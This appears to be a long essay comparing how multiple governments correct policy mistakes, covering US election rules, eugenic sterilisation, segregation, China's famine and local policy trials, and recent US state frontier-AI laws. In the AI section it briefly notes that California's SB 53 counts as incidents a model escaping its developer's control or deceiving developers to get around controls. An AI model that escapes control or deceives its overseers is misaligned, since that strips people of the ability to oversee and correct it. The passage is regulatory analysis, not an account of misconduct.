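The most worrying thing states could learn from one another is how to make a government harder to remove. Grumbach (2022), in *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, scored the quality of each state's elections from 2000 to 2018 using 51 indicators, such as waiting times at polling stations, registration rules and gerrymandering (drawing district boundaries to favour one party). He then compared changes in scores between states where Republicans took full control and other states. Republican control lowered a state's score by a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are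 spread. Close competition between the parties, the ideological distance between them and changes in a state's racial make-up had little effect on their own.

North Carolina fell the furthest. In 2000 it was among the highest-scoring states and had been making it easier to register and vote early. Republicans won the legislature in 2010 and redrew the districts. After winning the governorship in 2012, they passed a strict voter identification law and cut back early voting in areas with many Black voters. In 2018 they won 50.3 per cent of the two-party vote for Congress but ten of the state's 13 seats.

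Part of Grumbach's result depends on what counts as democracy. States score lower on the index if they require voters to show identification, which many Republicans regard as a protection for elections, and higher if they let people register on election day. Illinois rose to the top group by 2018 even though Democrats had drawn its congressional districts to their own advantage. Grumbach recalculated the index 100,000 times with random weights on the indicators and still found the Republican effect, but changing the weights cannot settle which indicators belong in the index. The gerrymandering evidence is harder to dismiss because those indicators measure an advantage to either party.

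The index also doesn't show how the measures spread. Republican governments in states as different as Alabama and Wisconsin made similar changes. They may have copied each other, or national organisations may have given them all the same bills. Later events look more like copying, which crossed party lines and happened faster than useful policies usually spread. In August 2025 Texas redrew its congressional districts in the middle of the decade to gain Republican seats. Missouri and North Carolina had followed by the end of October, and in November Californians approved a new map that favoured Democrats.

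### Compulsory sterilisation

In 1907 Indiana became the first state to authorise the compulsory sterilisation of prisoners and patients whom officials considered unfit to have children. The law rested on eugenics, the belief that governments could improve a population by controlling who reproduced. About fifteen states had passed similar laws by 1917, and about thirty eventually did. Together they sterilised more than 60,000 people, a third of them in California.

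Some error correction took place early on, when governors vetoed several sterilisation bills and courts in states including New Jersey and Indiana struck laws down. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin studied these defeats and in 1922 published a survey of the state laws and court cases, with a model law designed to survive a legal challenge. Virginia passed a version of it in 1924. The states had served as laboratories, but eugenicists had used the results to learn how to get laws past judges, and nobody had learned whether sterilisation did any good.

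Virginia's officials then arranged a test case. They chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, and claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were "feeble-minded". The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer, a former director of the institution, had barely defended her, and that her daughter went on to make her school's honour roll. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Brandeis joined the majority, and a year later, in a dissent about wiretapping, he cited the decision as an example of how the Constitution let governments respond to modern conditions. He showed the same restraint towards Oklahoma's ice law in 1932, though Buck had much more to lose than Liebmann did.

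The decision in *Buck* encouraged more states to pass sterilisation laws. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilisation of repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers. It did not overrule *Buck*, and many states kept their laws until the 1960s or 1970s. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after the Second World War.

Comparing states did little to expose the mistake. The promised benefit, a healthier population, lay generations away, and the victims were shut in institutions where few outsiders saw them. They could not leave the state, or even the building. Better evidence came from arithmetic. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett assumed, as many eugenicists did, that feeble-mindedness was a simple recessive trait, which a child has only after inheriting it from both parents. If one person in 100 has such a trait and none of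 them reproduce, the number of generations needed to reduce it to one in 1,000 is

n = 1/√0.001 − 1/√0.01 ≈ 22

or more than five centuries. Most of the carriers are healthy, so sterilising the people who show the trait hardly reduces it. Punnett published this before half of the states that passed sterilisation laws had done so. Respected scientists and universities were teaching eugenics, so this was a common-cause error, and having many legislatures gave limited protection against it.

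Political fragmentation did protect some Americans from sterilisation laws. About twenty states never passed one, partly because of Catholic opposition in places such as Louisiana. Germany's national law of 1933, which drew on Laughlin's model, led to the sterilisation of about 400,000 people in little more than a decade, in a country with about half of America's population. Britain also had a single national legislature, but in 1931 it refused even to consider a bill for voluntary sterilisation. A single government could avoid the mistake completely or make it on a scale that no group of American states approached, much as one would expect when one jurisdiction decides instead of ten.

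### Segregation and the Great Migration

Southern states also learned from one another how to keep Black citizens from voting. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test, which officials applied much more harshly to Black applicants. When the Supreme Court let these rules stand in 1898, other states had good reason to think similar ones would survive. Louisiana introduced its own version that year, with an exemption for men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

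The same governments required segregation in schools, trains and other public places. *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion* describes them as undemocratic regimes inside a larger country and says they ended only about fifty years ago. It also gives reasons to expect that recent democratic erosion in some states will not bring them back.

A comparison between governments helps correct an error only if someone with power regards it as an error. White southern politicians could see that northern states managed without segregation laws, even though discrimination was common in the North too. But they did not think segregation had failed, and they had taken the vote away from most of the people who did.

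The departure of Black workers did not force the southern states to reform either. When they began moving north in large numbers during the First World War, some towns tried to stop them. Macon, in Georgia, demanded a licence fee of $25,000 from anyone recruiting workers for jobs elsewhere. The economist Robert Margo has argued that the fear of losing workers led some white southerners to support better Black schools, so competition for residents had some effect, but it did not give Black southerners the vote or end segregation.

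A much larger movement followed between 1940 and 1970, when more than 4 million African Americans left the South, which lost 40 per cent of its 1940 Black population. They changed the politics of the places they moved to, and so helped to change national law. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021) estimate in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* that each additional percentage point in the Black share of a northern or western county's population raised the Democratic share of its congressional vote by 1.8 points. Outside the South, the Democrats had by then become the party more favourable to racial equality.

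Migrants may have chosen places that were already becoming more sympathetic to civil rights, so Calderon and colleagues used older patterns of settlement to predict arrivals. If people from Mississippi had already settled in Chicago, for example, a wave of departures from Mississippi would bring more newcomers to Chicago regardless of the city's politics. The method assumes that those older settlements, combined with later departures from particular southern states, were not linked to changes in support for civil rights except through the migrants' arrival.

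The new arrivals' votes alone could not account for a rise of 1.8 points. By one rough calculation, about seven white voters must have switched to the Democrats for every ten Black migrants. White people also joined civil rights demonstrations, and newspapers in counties that had received more migrants were more likely to report lynchings in the South. Protests were more common where industrial unions were strong, which is consistent with an alliance between Black voters and white union members. Branches of the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, spread from 213 northern and western counties in 1940 to 293 in 1960.

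On average, members of Congress whose districts had received more migrants responded by taking more liberal positions on race. They were also more likely to sign discharge petitions for civil rights bills. Southern committee chairmen often blocked these bills, and a discharge petition forces a bill out of committee for a vote if a majority of the House signs it. But legislators also moved further apart on race, both between the parties and within them.

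The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but ten years later only about one Black child in fifty in the former Confederacy attended school with white children. Federal enforcement of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought much faster change. In Mississippi, the proportion of Black adults registered to vote rose from under 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent in 1967.

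Migration was one cause among several, and protest by Black southerners who stayed, often at great risk, was another. But Black southerners who left Mississippi for Chicago gained a vote in elections for Congress, which still made laws for Mississippi, whereas a Huguenot weaver who fled to Prussia lost whatever influence he had over Louis XIV.

The same central government had tolerated segregation for most of a century. The Supreme Court approved it in 1896, southern senators blocked civil rights bills for decades, and the army segregated its soldiers until after the Second World War. White northerners may also have found it easier to support civil rights while the changes fell mainly on the South. Calderon and colleagues point out that Congress did not ban housing discrimination, a main way of keeping northern cities segregated, until 1968, and that busing children to integrate northern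 schools became a major conflict only in the early 1970s.

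## Can a unified state correct its own mistakes?

The Chinese Communist Party caused the deadliest famine in recorded history and dismantled the collective farms behind it some twenty years later without losing power. Since 1980 it has tested hundreds of policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationwide. Imperial China was often inventive under unified rule, but the People's Republic is a better test of error correction because researchers can trace its policies and measure some of their effects.

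### The famine of 1959–61

By the late 1950s the Chinese state controlled the production, storage and distribution of food. About 80 per cent of the population worked in agriculture, nearly all of them on collective farms. They ate in communal kitchens, and the government forbade them to store grain privately, trade it or move elsewhere. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise very quickly. It took workers off the land to make steel and build dams. Grain production per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, partly because of bad weather, but the state took a larger share of the harvest than the year before. It used the grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves. In early 1960 the communal kitchens ran out of food.

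Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. They differ so much because many deaths went unrecorded and because each estimate depends on an assumption about how many people would have died anyway.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that rural areas kept about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, enough to feed the countryside as a whole. It puts the average need across all ages at 804 calories for survival and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children. The lower figure is debatable, but the food available exceeded even the higher one. To leave too little on average for survival, the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, several times the official rate.

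Millions therefore starved because of how the grain was divided. During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in other years.

### Why the best farmland suffered most

Meng and colleagues trace this pattern to the way the state collected grain. Early each year, the central government set a target for every province, which divided it among its prefectures, which divided theirs among counties. The government aimed to take whatever a region produced beyond its own needs, so productive regions gave up a larger share. But officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based the targets on harvests from two or more years earlier. In the autumn, collectors took the planned amount, however bad the harvest had been.

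An example from the study shows what this does in a bad year. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain. Harvests are normal four years out of five and a fifth smaller in the other year. The government sets fixed deliveries that would give everyone the same amount on average.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
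| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest comes to 336 tons, enough to give the two regions and the city 112 tons each, yet Region A falls below subsistence. Its harvest shrinks by 50 tons and Region B's by only 34, but both must still deliver as much to the city as before, so the city loses nothing.

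To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues used each province's earlier output and growth to estimate the harvest the government would have expected there. Official harvest figures from these years are unreliable, so they estimated actual harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population. Death rates were higher where the actual harvest fell further short of the expected one. By their rough calculation, inflexible collection explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. They found the same geographical pattern across 511 counties, using the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990.

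That leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16 per cent to political radicalism, which led some provinces to collect more grain. The main sample of 19 provinces also omits Sichuan, which by most accounts lost more people than any other province.

### How the mistake stayed hidden

Some local officials under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villagers or themselves, while others exaggerated them to meet their targets or win promotion. The first official figure for the 1958 harvest was 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the 200 million in later statistics. When a village failed to deliver its grain, Beijing could hardly tell whether the village was starving or lying. Officials could easily conclude that the peasants were hiding grain, and the party ran brutal campaigns to find it.

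Fixed targets were partly a sensible response to this dishonesty. An official had less to gain by lying if the state would take the same amount whatever he reported. But this also meant that truthfully reporting a bad harvest did not reduce the amount taken.

The government had also damaged its own sources of information. In a political purge in 1957, it sent many of its statisticians for "re-education". Mao cut meetings of the party's top committee from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959, several months before that autumn's grain collection, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the leadership that the Great Leap was going wrong. Mao dismissed him and began a new campaign against "rightists", giving other officials good reason to keep quiet. Meng and colleagues think the leadership could have saved many lives by believing Peng.

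The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large share of the victims had already died. It then sent workers back to the villages, cut urban rations and let families cook at home and grow some of their own food. In 1961 it released grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. It used up some 30 million tons of reserves, much of which had been in storage while people starved.

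Political division would not have guaranteed a better result. When drought struck north-west China in the late 1920s, rival armies controlled much of the north and kept railway wagons for their own use, so relief grain sat in eastern cities. Several million people died. But no warlord could have imposed one system of grain collection on the whole country.

### Household farming

The government ended the famine without giving up collective farming. It had evidence for an alternative as early as 1961. That year Zeng Xisheng, party secretary of Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces, let households farm plots of collective land and keep part of what they grew above a quota. Most of the province's farming teams soon adopted the system. Mao tolerated it for a while, then decided it was a step back towards capitalism. In 1962 the party removed Zeng and restored collective work.

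Mao died in 1976. Two years later another drought hit Anhui, and the new party secretary, Wan Li, let peasants plant land that the collectives could not use. That winter, 18 households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's fields. They promised to raise the children of any village leader who went to prison for it. The party has since turned Xiaogang into a legend, so the reports of its spectacular first harvest deserve some caution. But local officials did protect the village, and Wan let other villages divide their land too.

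The economist Justin Yifu Lin reported that 1 per cent of China's farming teams had switched to household farming by the end of 1979, 14 per cent by 1980, 45 per cent by 1981 and 98 per cent by 1983. The central government still prohibited the system when Xiaogang adopted it, allowed it in poor and remote areas in 1980, and endorsed it generally only in 1982. Lin estimated that household farming accounted for about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices for grain also contributed.

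This was error correction much as Brandeis imagined it, and Luo and colleagues cite household farming as a policy that began locally and then became national. But the experiment also needed protection from above. The legal scholar Yueduan Wang argues in *Laboratories of authoritarianism* that Chinese experiments come from rivalry between party factions. Local leaders have wide discretion over policy, but the centre controls their appointment, so they use their provinces to test ideas that their faction favours. Wan was an ally of Deng Xiaoping, who was then taking power from Mao's chosen successor. Deng had already defended household farming in 1962, but Mao overruled him. The evidence from Anhui was good even then, but Beijing did not accept it until its leadership had changed.

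### Six hundred trials

Under Deng, local policy trials became a normal way to govern. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the system "experimentation under hierarchy". A ministry publishes guidelines for a trial and chooses where to run it, or sometimes asks for volunteers. Local governments work out the details, and the centre decides whether to extend the policy "from point to surface". The party had learned this method in the 1940s, when it could not carry out land reform everywhere at once. The leaders usually knew then what policy they wanted, but later trials were more open-ended.

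In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy trials between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The number of trials confirms Cai and Treisman's point that a central government need not treat every region alike. Ministries explicitly cancelled few of the failed trials, which usually stopped expanding instead. This limits the harm but makes it harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong.

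The successes were less informative than they looked. The government's planning commission recommends choosing representative places, but more than 80 per cent of the trials were in richer-than-average areas. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Ambitious local leaders were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places run by officials they had ties to. During a trial, local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, particularly where the leader had good prospects of promotion. They did not spend this extra money when the policy went national.

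Suppose a policy would raise outcomes by 3 points in the richest third of places and lower them by 2 points in the rest. Adopting it everywhere would lower the average outcome by a third of a point. But if the government tests it only in rich places, and their leaders' extra effort adds another point, the trial will show a gain of 4 points.

A government that knew about these biases could allow for them. To test whether the central government did so, Wang and Yang looked at places that received a windfall from land sales during a trial. The extra money was not evidence of the policy's quality, yet it made national adoption more likely. After adoption, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others. These details come from a draft, but in the published version Wang and Yang (2025) still conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the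 results.

The biases all make success more likely, so the trials are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. A policy that fails in a rich city with an ambitious mayor will probably fail elsewhere too. A central government could remove much of the bias by choosing trial sites at random, which the fifty American states could do only by agreement. China's ministries had this power but rarely chose representative samples.

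### Where new policies begin

Most new policies in China did not start as central trials. Luo and colleagues traced where policies first appeared using 3.7 million government documents. They took policy names from the annual reports in which prefectures, the level of government below provinces, list what they did the previous year. They kept specific policies, such as a scheme that makes a named official responsible for each river, and dropped slogans such as "promoting environmental protection". This left them with 115,679 policies in use between 2004 and 2020. They then searched all the documents for the first appearance of each name.

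About 82 per cent of the policies began with local governments. Nearly a third of these never spread beyond the place where they began, and about a quarter eventually became national policies or official trials. The method gives every policy equal weight, so a minor parking scheme counts as much as a reform of farming. Still, the results show that a one-party state can leave much policy invention to local governments.

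China's personnel system partly solved the free-rider problem that Rose-Ackerman described. Before 2013, local leaders whose policies spread widely were more likely to win promotion, even after allowing for economic growth in their areas. In effect, the party rewarded them for experiments that helped other places. The party also moves officials around, so Luo and colleagues could compare the same official in different places and different officials in the same place. Differences between officials explained about five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between places.

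Rewarding officials in this way also affected which policies spread. When the leader of the prefecture that had introduced a policy left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by 41.6 per cent and did not recover. Adoption had shown no sign of declining beforehand, so the departure probably caused the fall. The policy's quality had not changed, but nobody was promoting it any longer.

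Officials were also reluctant to copy their rivals. Two prefectures' policies differed more when their leaders were similar in age, education and career, and so were competing for the same jobs. Luo and colleagues followed the same pairs of prefectures as their leaders changed, so permanent differences between the places can't explain the result. They suggest that such rivalry is why Beijing rejected Shanghai's well-regarded auctions for car licence plates and later chose a lottery. The average effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the leaders' similarity reduced the similarity of their prefectures' policies by only about 0.2 per cent, while the same increase in economic similarity raised it by 2.5 per cent. But the party tends to post similar officials to similar economies, so the places with the most to learn from each other were often run by rivals.

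### Centralisation after 2013

Xi Jinping became party leader in late 2012 and soon strengthened central control. The share of prefectures' policies that came from the centre or had its backing rose from about 30 per cent to 42 per cent. New central policies reached nearly three times as many prefectures within three years as they had before, and local versions copied the central wording more closely. Quickly adopting central policies improved an official's chances of promotion, while inventing new ones no longer did. Xi had risen under the old system, and by Luo and colleagues' measure, Zhejiang was the most innovative province in China when he was its party secretary.

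To judge whether the change did harm, Luo and colleagues looked at industrial policies, which have fairly clear aims. One of their two measures of how well an industry suits a place uses private investment from the ten years before the policy:

suitability = industry's share of investment in the prefecture / industry's share of investment nationally

One measure of how well a policy suits a place is the industry's share of local investment divided by its share of national investment. If carmaking received 6 per cent of investment in a prefecture and 2 per cent nationally, the prefecture would score 3 for cars. The other measure is whether the industry's suppliers were already nearby. On these measures, policies from the centre were 18 to 22 per cent less suited to the places that adopted them than local policies were. After 2013, for instance, central directives pushed wind power into Hunan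 and Hubei, which have little wind, and left some "ghost wind farms".

When a prefecture promoted an industry that suited it better, by one standard deviation on the investment score, output afterwards was about 29 per cent higher. The equivalent figure for the supplier measure was only 8 per cent. These estimates allow for anything that affected a whole prefecture or a whole industry in a given year, such as a local recession or a national boom in solar panels, and for lasting differences in how well each industry did in each place. Better-suited industries had not been growing faster before the policy began.

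Luo and colleagues combined these findings to estimate the annual effects of centralisation. They attributed the harms to 2,562 industrial policies that would have been local under the 2012 system, and the benefits to officials no longer avoiding their rivals' ideas once the party stopped rewarding innovation.

| Annual effect | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 580 billion yuan | 121 billion yuan |
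| Exports | 437 billion yuan | 91 billion yuan |
| Patent filings | 10,486 | 2,194 |

The costs are more than four times the benefits in each row, but the amounts are much less certain than the table suggests. In a summary published in February 2026, Luo and colleagues still put the ratio above four to one but gave losses of 400 billion yuan in output, 32 billion in exports and about 750 patents. They do not explain in the summary why the amounts changed.

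The calculation also covers only industrial policy and judges it by the government's own goals, so it does not measure whether people were better off. A factory that a city gained through subsidies may have taken business from another city, which would count as a success in this comparison but add little to the country's output. The centre was more likely than local governments to promote polluting industries and those important to national security, where it may have had good reasons to coordinate. The data also leave out policies that officials thought of but never dared to try. Other changes in China's economy after 2013 may have contributed to the trends.

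The study's most important omission for error correction is how quickly governments abandon failed policies. It measures only how policies start and spread, and whether industrial policies suit local conditions. Governments had officially voided about 7 per cent of the documents in its main database, but they may have stopped using others without officially voiding them.

### What the centre permits

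China's local governments supplied most of the variety in policy that the case for many governments requires, without being independent. Their trials also kept many failures local. But they could not make the central government act on what they learned.

China's one-child policy is an example of a mistake that a unified state was slow to correct. In 1985 the government let Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, allow couples two children if they married late and spaced the births. By the 2000 census, Yicheng's population had grown more slowly than the country's. Several other areas with similar exemptions also had low birth rates. One county could be unusual, but the government had decades to repeat the trial more widely. Instead, it kept the national limit until 2015. The family-planning bureaucracy employed many people and collected fines, so it had little reason to publicise the results.

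Anhui could not keep household farming in 1962, whereas an independent state in the same position could have kept its policy whatever its neighbours decided. China lacked the durable division of authority that Weingast required, and it still lacked one in 2013, when the party could remove the rewards for local innovation without changing the constitution. Local governments continued to invent policies afterwards, and a typical new policy still reached about five prefectures within three years. A future leader could restore the rewards as quickly as Xi's government removed them, but no province can force him to do so.

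## American state AI laws as a current test

Unlike China's local governments, American states have secure powers, at least until Congress overrides them, and since 2024 they have used these powers to regulate AI. One series of laws aims to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Another tries to stop discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In both series, states copied and revised one another's laws within months, before the laws had produced any results.

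### From a veto to annual audits

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Maria Bustamante recounts that Wiener amended it that August on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. It then passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

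Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill, and he denied that it lacked an empirical basis. Both men were discussing evidence of what AI could do, but no state had tried such a law, so nobody had evidence of its effects.

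Newsom had also asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their report drew on published research and the history of other industries, such as tobacco. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to match. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

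SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require audits.

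The law Newsom signed still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, as the vetoed bill did. The legislature partly addressed his objection by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and the two now have the same thresholds and use the same language about frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York dropped its ban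 on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules.

When Hochul signed the amendments, SB 53 had been in force for less than three months, and California had not yet published any findings about incidents. New York had good reasons for copying SB 53, to make the law clearer and more consistent, but it could not have known whether SB 53 worked.

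Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. The Senate's version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other, bans payments that depend on the audit's results, and gives auditors access to unredacted documents. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers clarified the audit rules to meet concerns from Republicans, the AI developer Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. These changes responded to predictions about how audits would work, since no state had yet required them.

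SB 1047 had also included audits. The idea survived one governor's veto because another state could take it up, much as Columbus could turn to another monarch after one refused him.

California enacted two more AI laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, credits the governor's expert panel with the idea in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, who will have to register with the state from 2029 to carry out the audits it covers. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators loosened one safeguard. The bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during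 the audit.

| Law | What it copied | What it dropped | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Computing threshold from SB 1047 | Compulsory audits and SB 1047's liability rules | Revenue threshold and published frameworks |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York, 2026 | California's thresholds, frameworks and transparency reports | Its own cost threshold, higher penalties and ban on unreasonably risky releases | 72-hour reporting and an office that can write rules |
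| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | California's framework, New York's 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million | Nothing major | Compulsory annual audits and fees to pay for oversight |
| SB 813, California, 2026 | Outside assessment, from the expert panel | Compulsion | Standards for organisations that assess AI |
| AB 1405, California, 2026 | Rules on auditors' independence | The 12-month employment ban in its own drafts | A public register of auditors |

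### Colorado's discrimination law

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first general state AI law. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. An employer whose software unfairly rejected older applicants, for example, could have broken the law without intending to discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations because he feared it would hamper innovation.

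The National Law Review reports that in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law violated free speech and burdened trade between states. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement not to enforce it for the time being. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that dropped the general duty of care and set narrower rules for automated decisions.

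The original law therefore never took effect, and Colorado revised it without finding out whether Polis was right about innovation and whether the law's supporters were right about discrimination. The replacement relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important testing requirements. If so, Colorado also gave up a source of evidence about whether the software discriminates.

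Texas had already made a similar change. Its first draft, in December 2024, resembled Colorado's law. But the version it enacted in June 2025, about eight months before Colorado's law was then due to start, covers discrimination only when it is intentional. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports a wider retreat, in which states dropped broad bills after governors judged them too burdensome and came back with narrower ones.

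Legislators did learn from Colorado which provisions companies would fight and on what legal grounds. This is closer to the political information that worried Michael Livermore than to evidence about a policy's effects. It has some value, since a law that courts would strike down protects nobody, but the court case did not decide whether Colorado's law was constitutional.

Connecticut may provide the missing evidence. Its rules on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2026. Researchers could compare hiring there with hiring in neighbouring states without such rules, before and after that date.

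### Why results will be hard to read

States have adopted different AI policies and copied from one another, but these policies have not yet produced the visible results that should decide which ones spread. More time will help reveal the results of hiring laws, but it will help less with frontier AI laws, because they all apply to the same few companies.

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If an auditor in Illinois finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, people in Texas get the improved model too. A comparison of the two states would then show no difference, even if the Illinois law had worked perfectly. Researchers would have to compare the periods before and after the law, but models also change greatly from year to year.

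Catastrophes are also too rare for us to judge a law by counting them. Suppose that without any law there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and that a good law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent with no law and 95 per cent with the law, so ten quiet years would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

The states will have to learn from smaller incidents and from audits instead. SB 53 makes this harder by defining incidents narrowly. A model that escapes its developer's control counts under the main provision only if someone dies or is injured. Another provision covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses would fall outside both provisions. Individual incident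 reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. This secrecy has benefits, such as keeping security weaknesses from attackers, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

Audits will be better at showing whether companies keep their promises than whether those promises are adequate. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with a cautious framework may fail its audit while a company with a lax one passes. Still, an auditor who can see internal documents may find problems that nobody would otherwise report.

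Most of this evidence is still to come. California's first incident report is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Illinois's audits also start in 2028, and the Senate version of the Illinois law set January 2029 as the deadline for the state's first report.

Once all three laws are in force, developers will have to report the same serious incident to officials in each state. If one office ignores a warning, another may act on it. But the officials will have less power than Frances Kelsey did, because none of the laws requires a state to approve a model before its release.

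### Washington's attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes most of the attempts to change that.

| Date | Federal proposal or action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states over AI laws, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
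| 20 March 2026 | White House framework asks Congress for a light national standard | Not law |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states adding some duties for AI developers | House bill, under revision |
| 19 November 2026 | Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed | Proposal for the revised bill |

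The FTC used Colorado's original AI law as its example of a state law that federal rules would displace, though Colorado had replaced it seven weeks earlier. EPIC argues that the agency has no authority to override state law. Despite the federal threats, states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The Justice Department joined the legal challenge to Colorado's law, but Governor Polis had disliked the law from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the federal pressure mattered.

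Supporters of a national rule argue that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty different state rules. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association cited online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, that small firms would bear the heaviest costs, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. President Trump argues that a clutter of state rules could make America lose its race with China.

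These costs are more plausible for laws on hiring or chatbots than for the frontier laws. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. But even specialists have to work to keep up with the differences. A July 2026 guide by Levi and colleagues lists a cost threshold and a 100-person threshold for New York that appear to come from a version of the law the state had already replaced.

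The better argument for national rules is that, without them, voters in a few states can set rules for products that people use in all fifty. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework". If so, they differ from the state experiments Brandeis described, which don't affect the rest of the country. California and Illinois apply the same reasoning when they forbid their own cities to make rival rules on these subjects.

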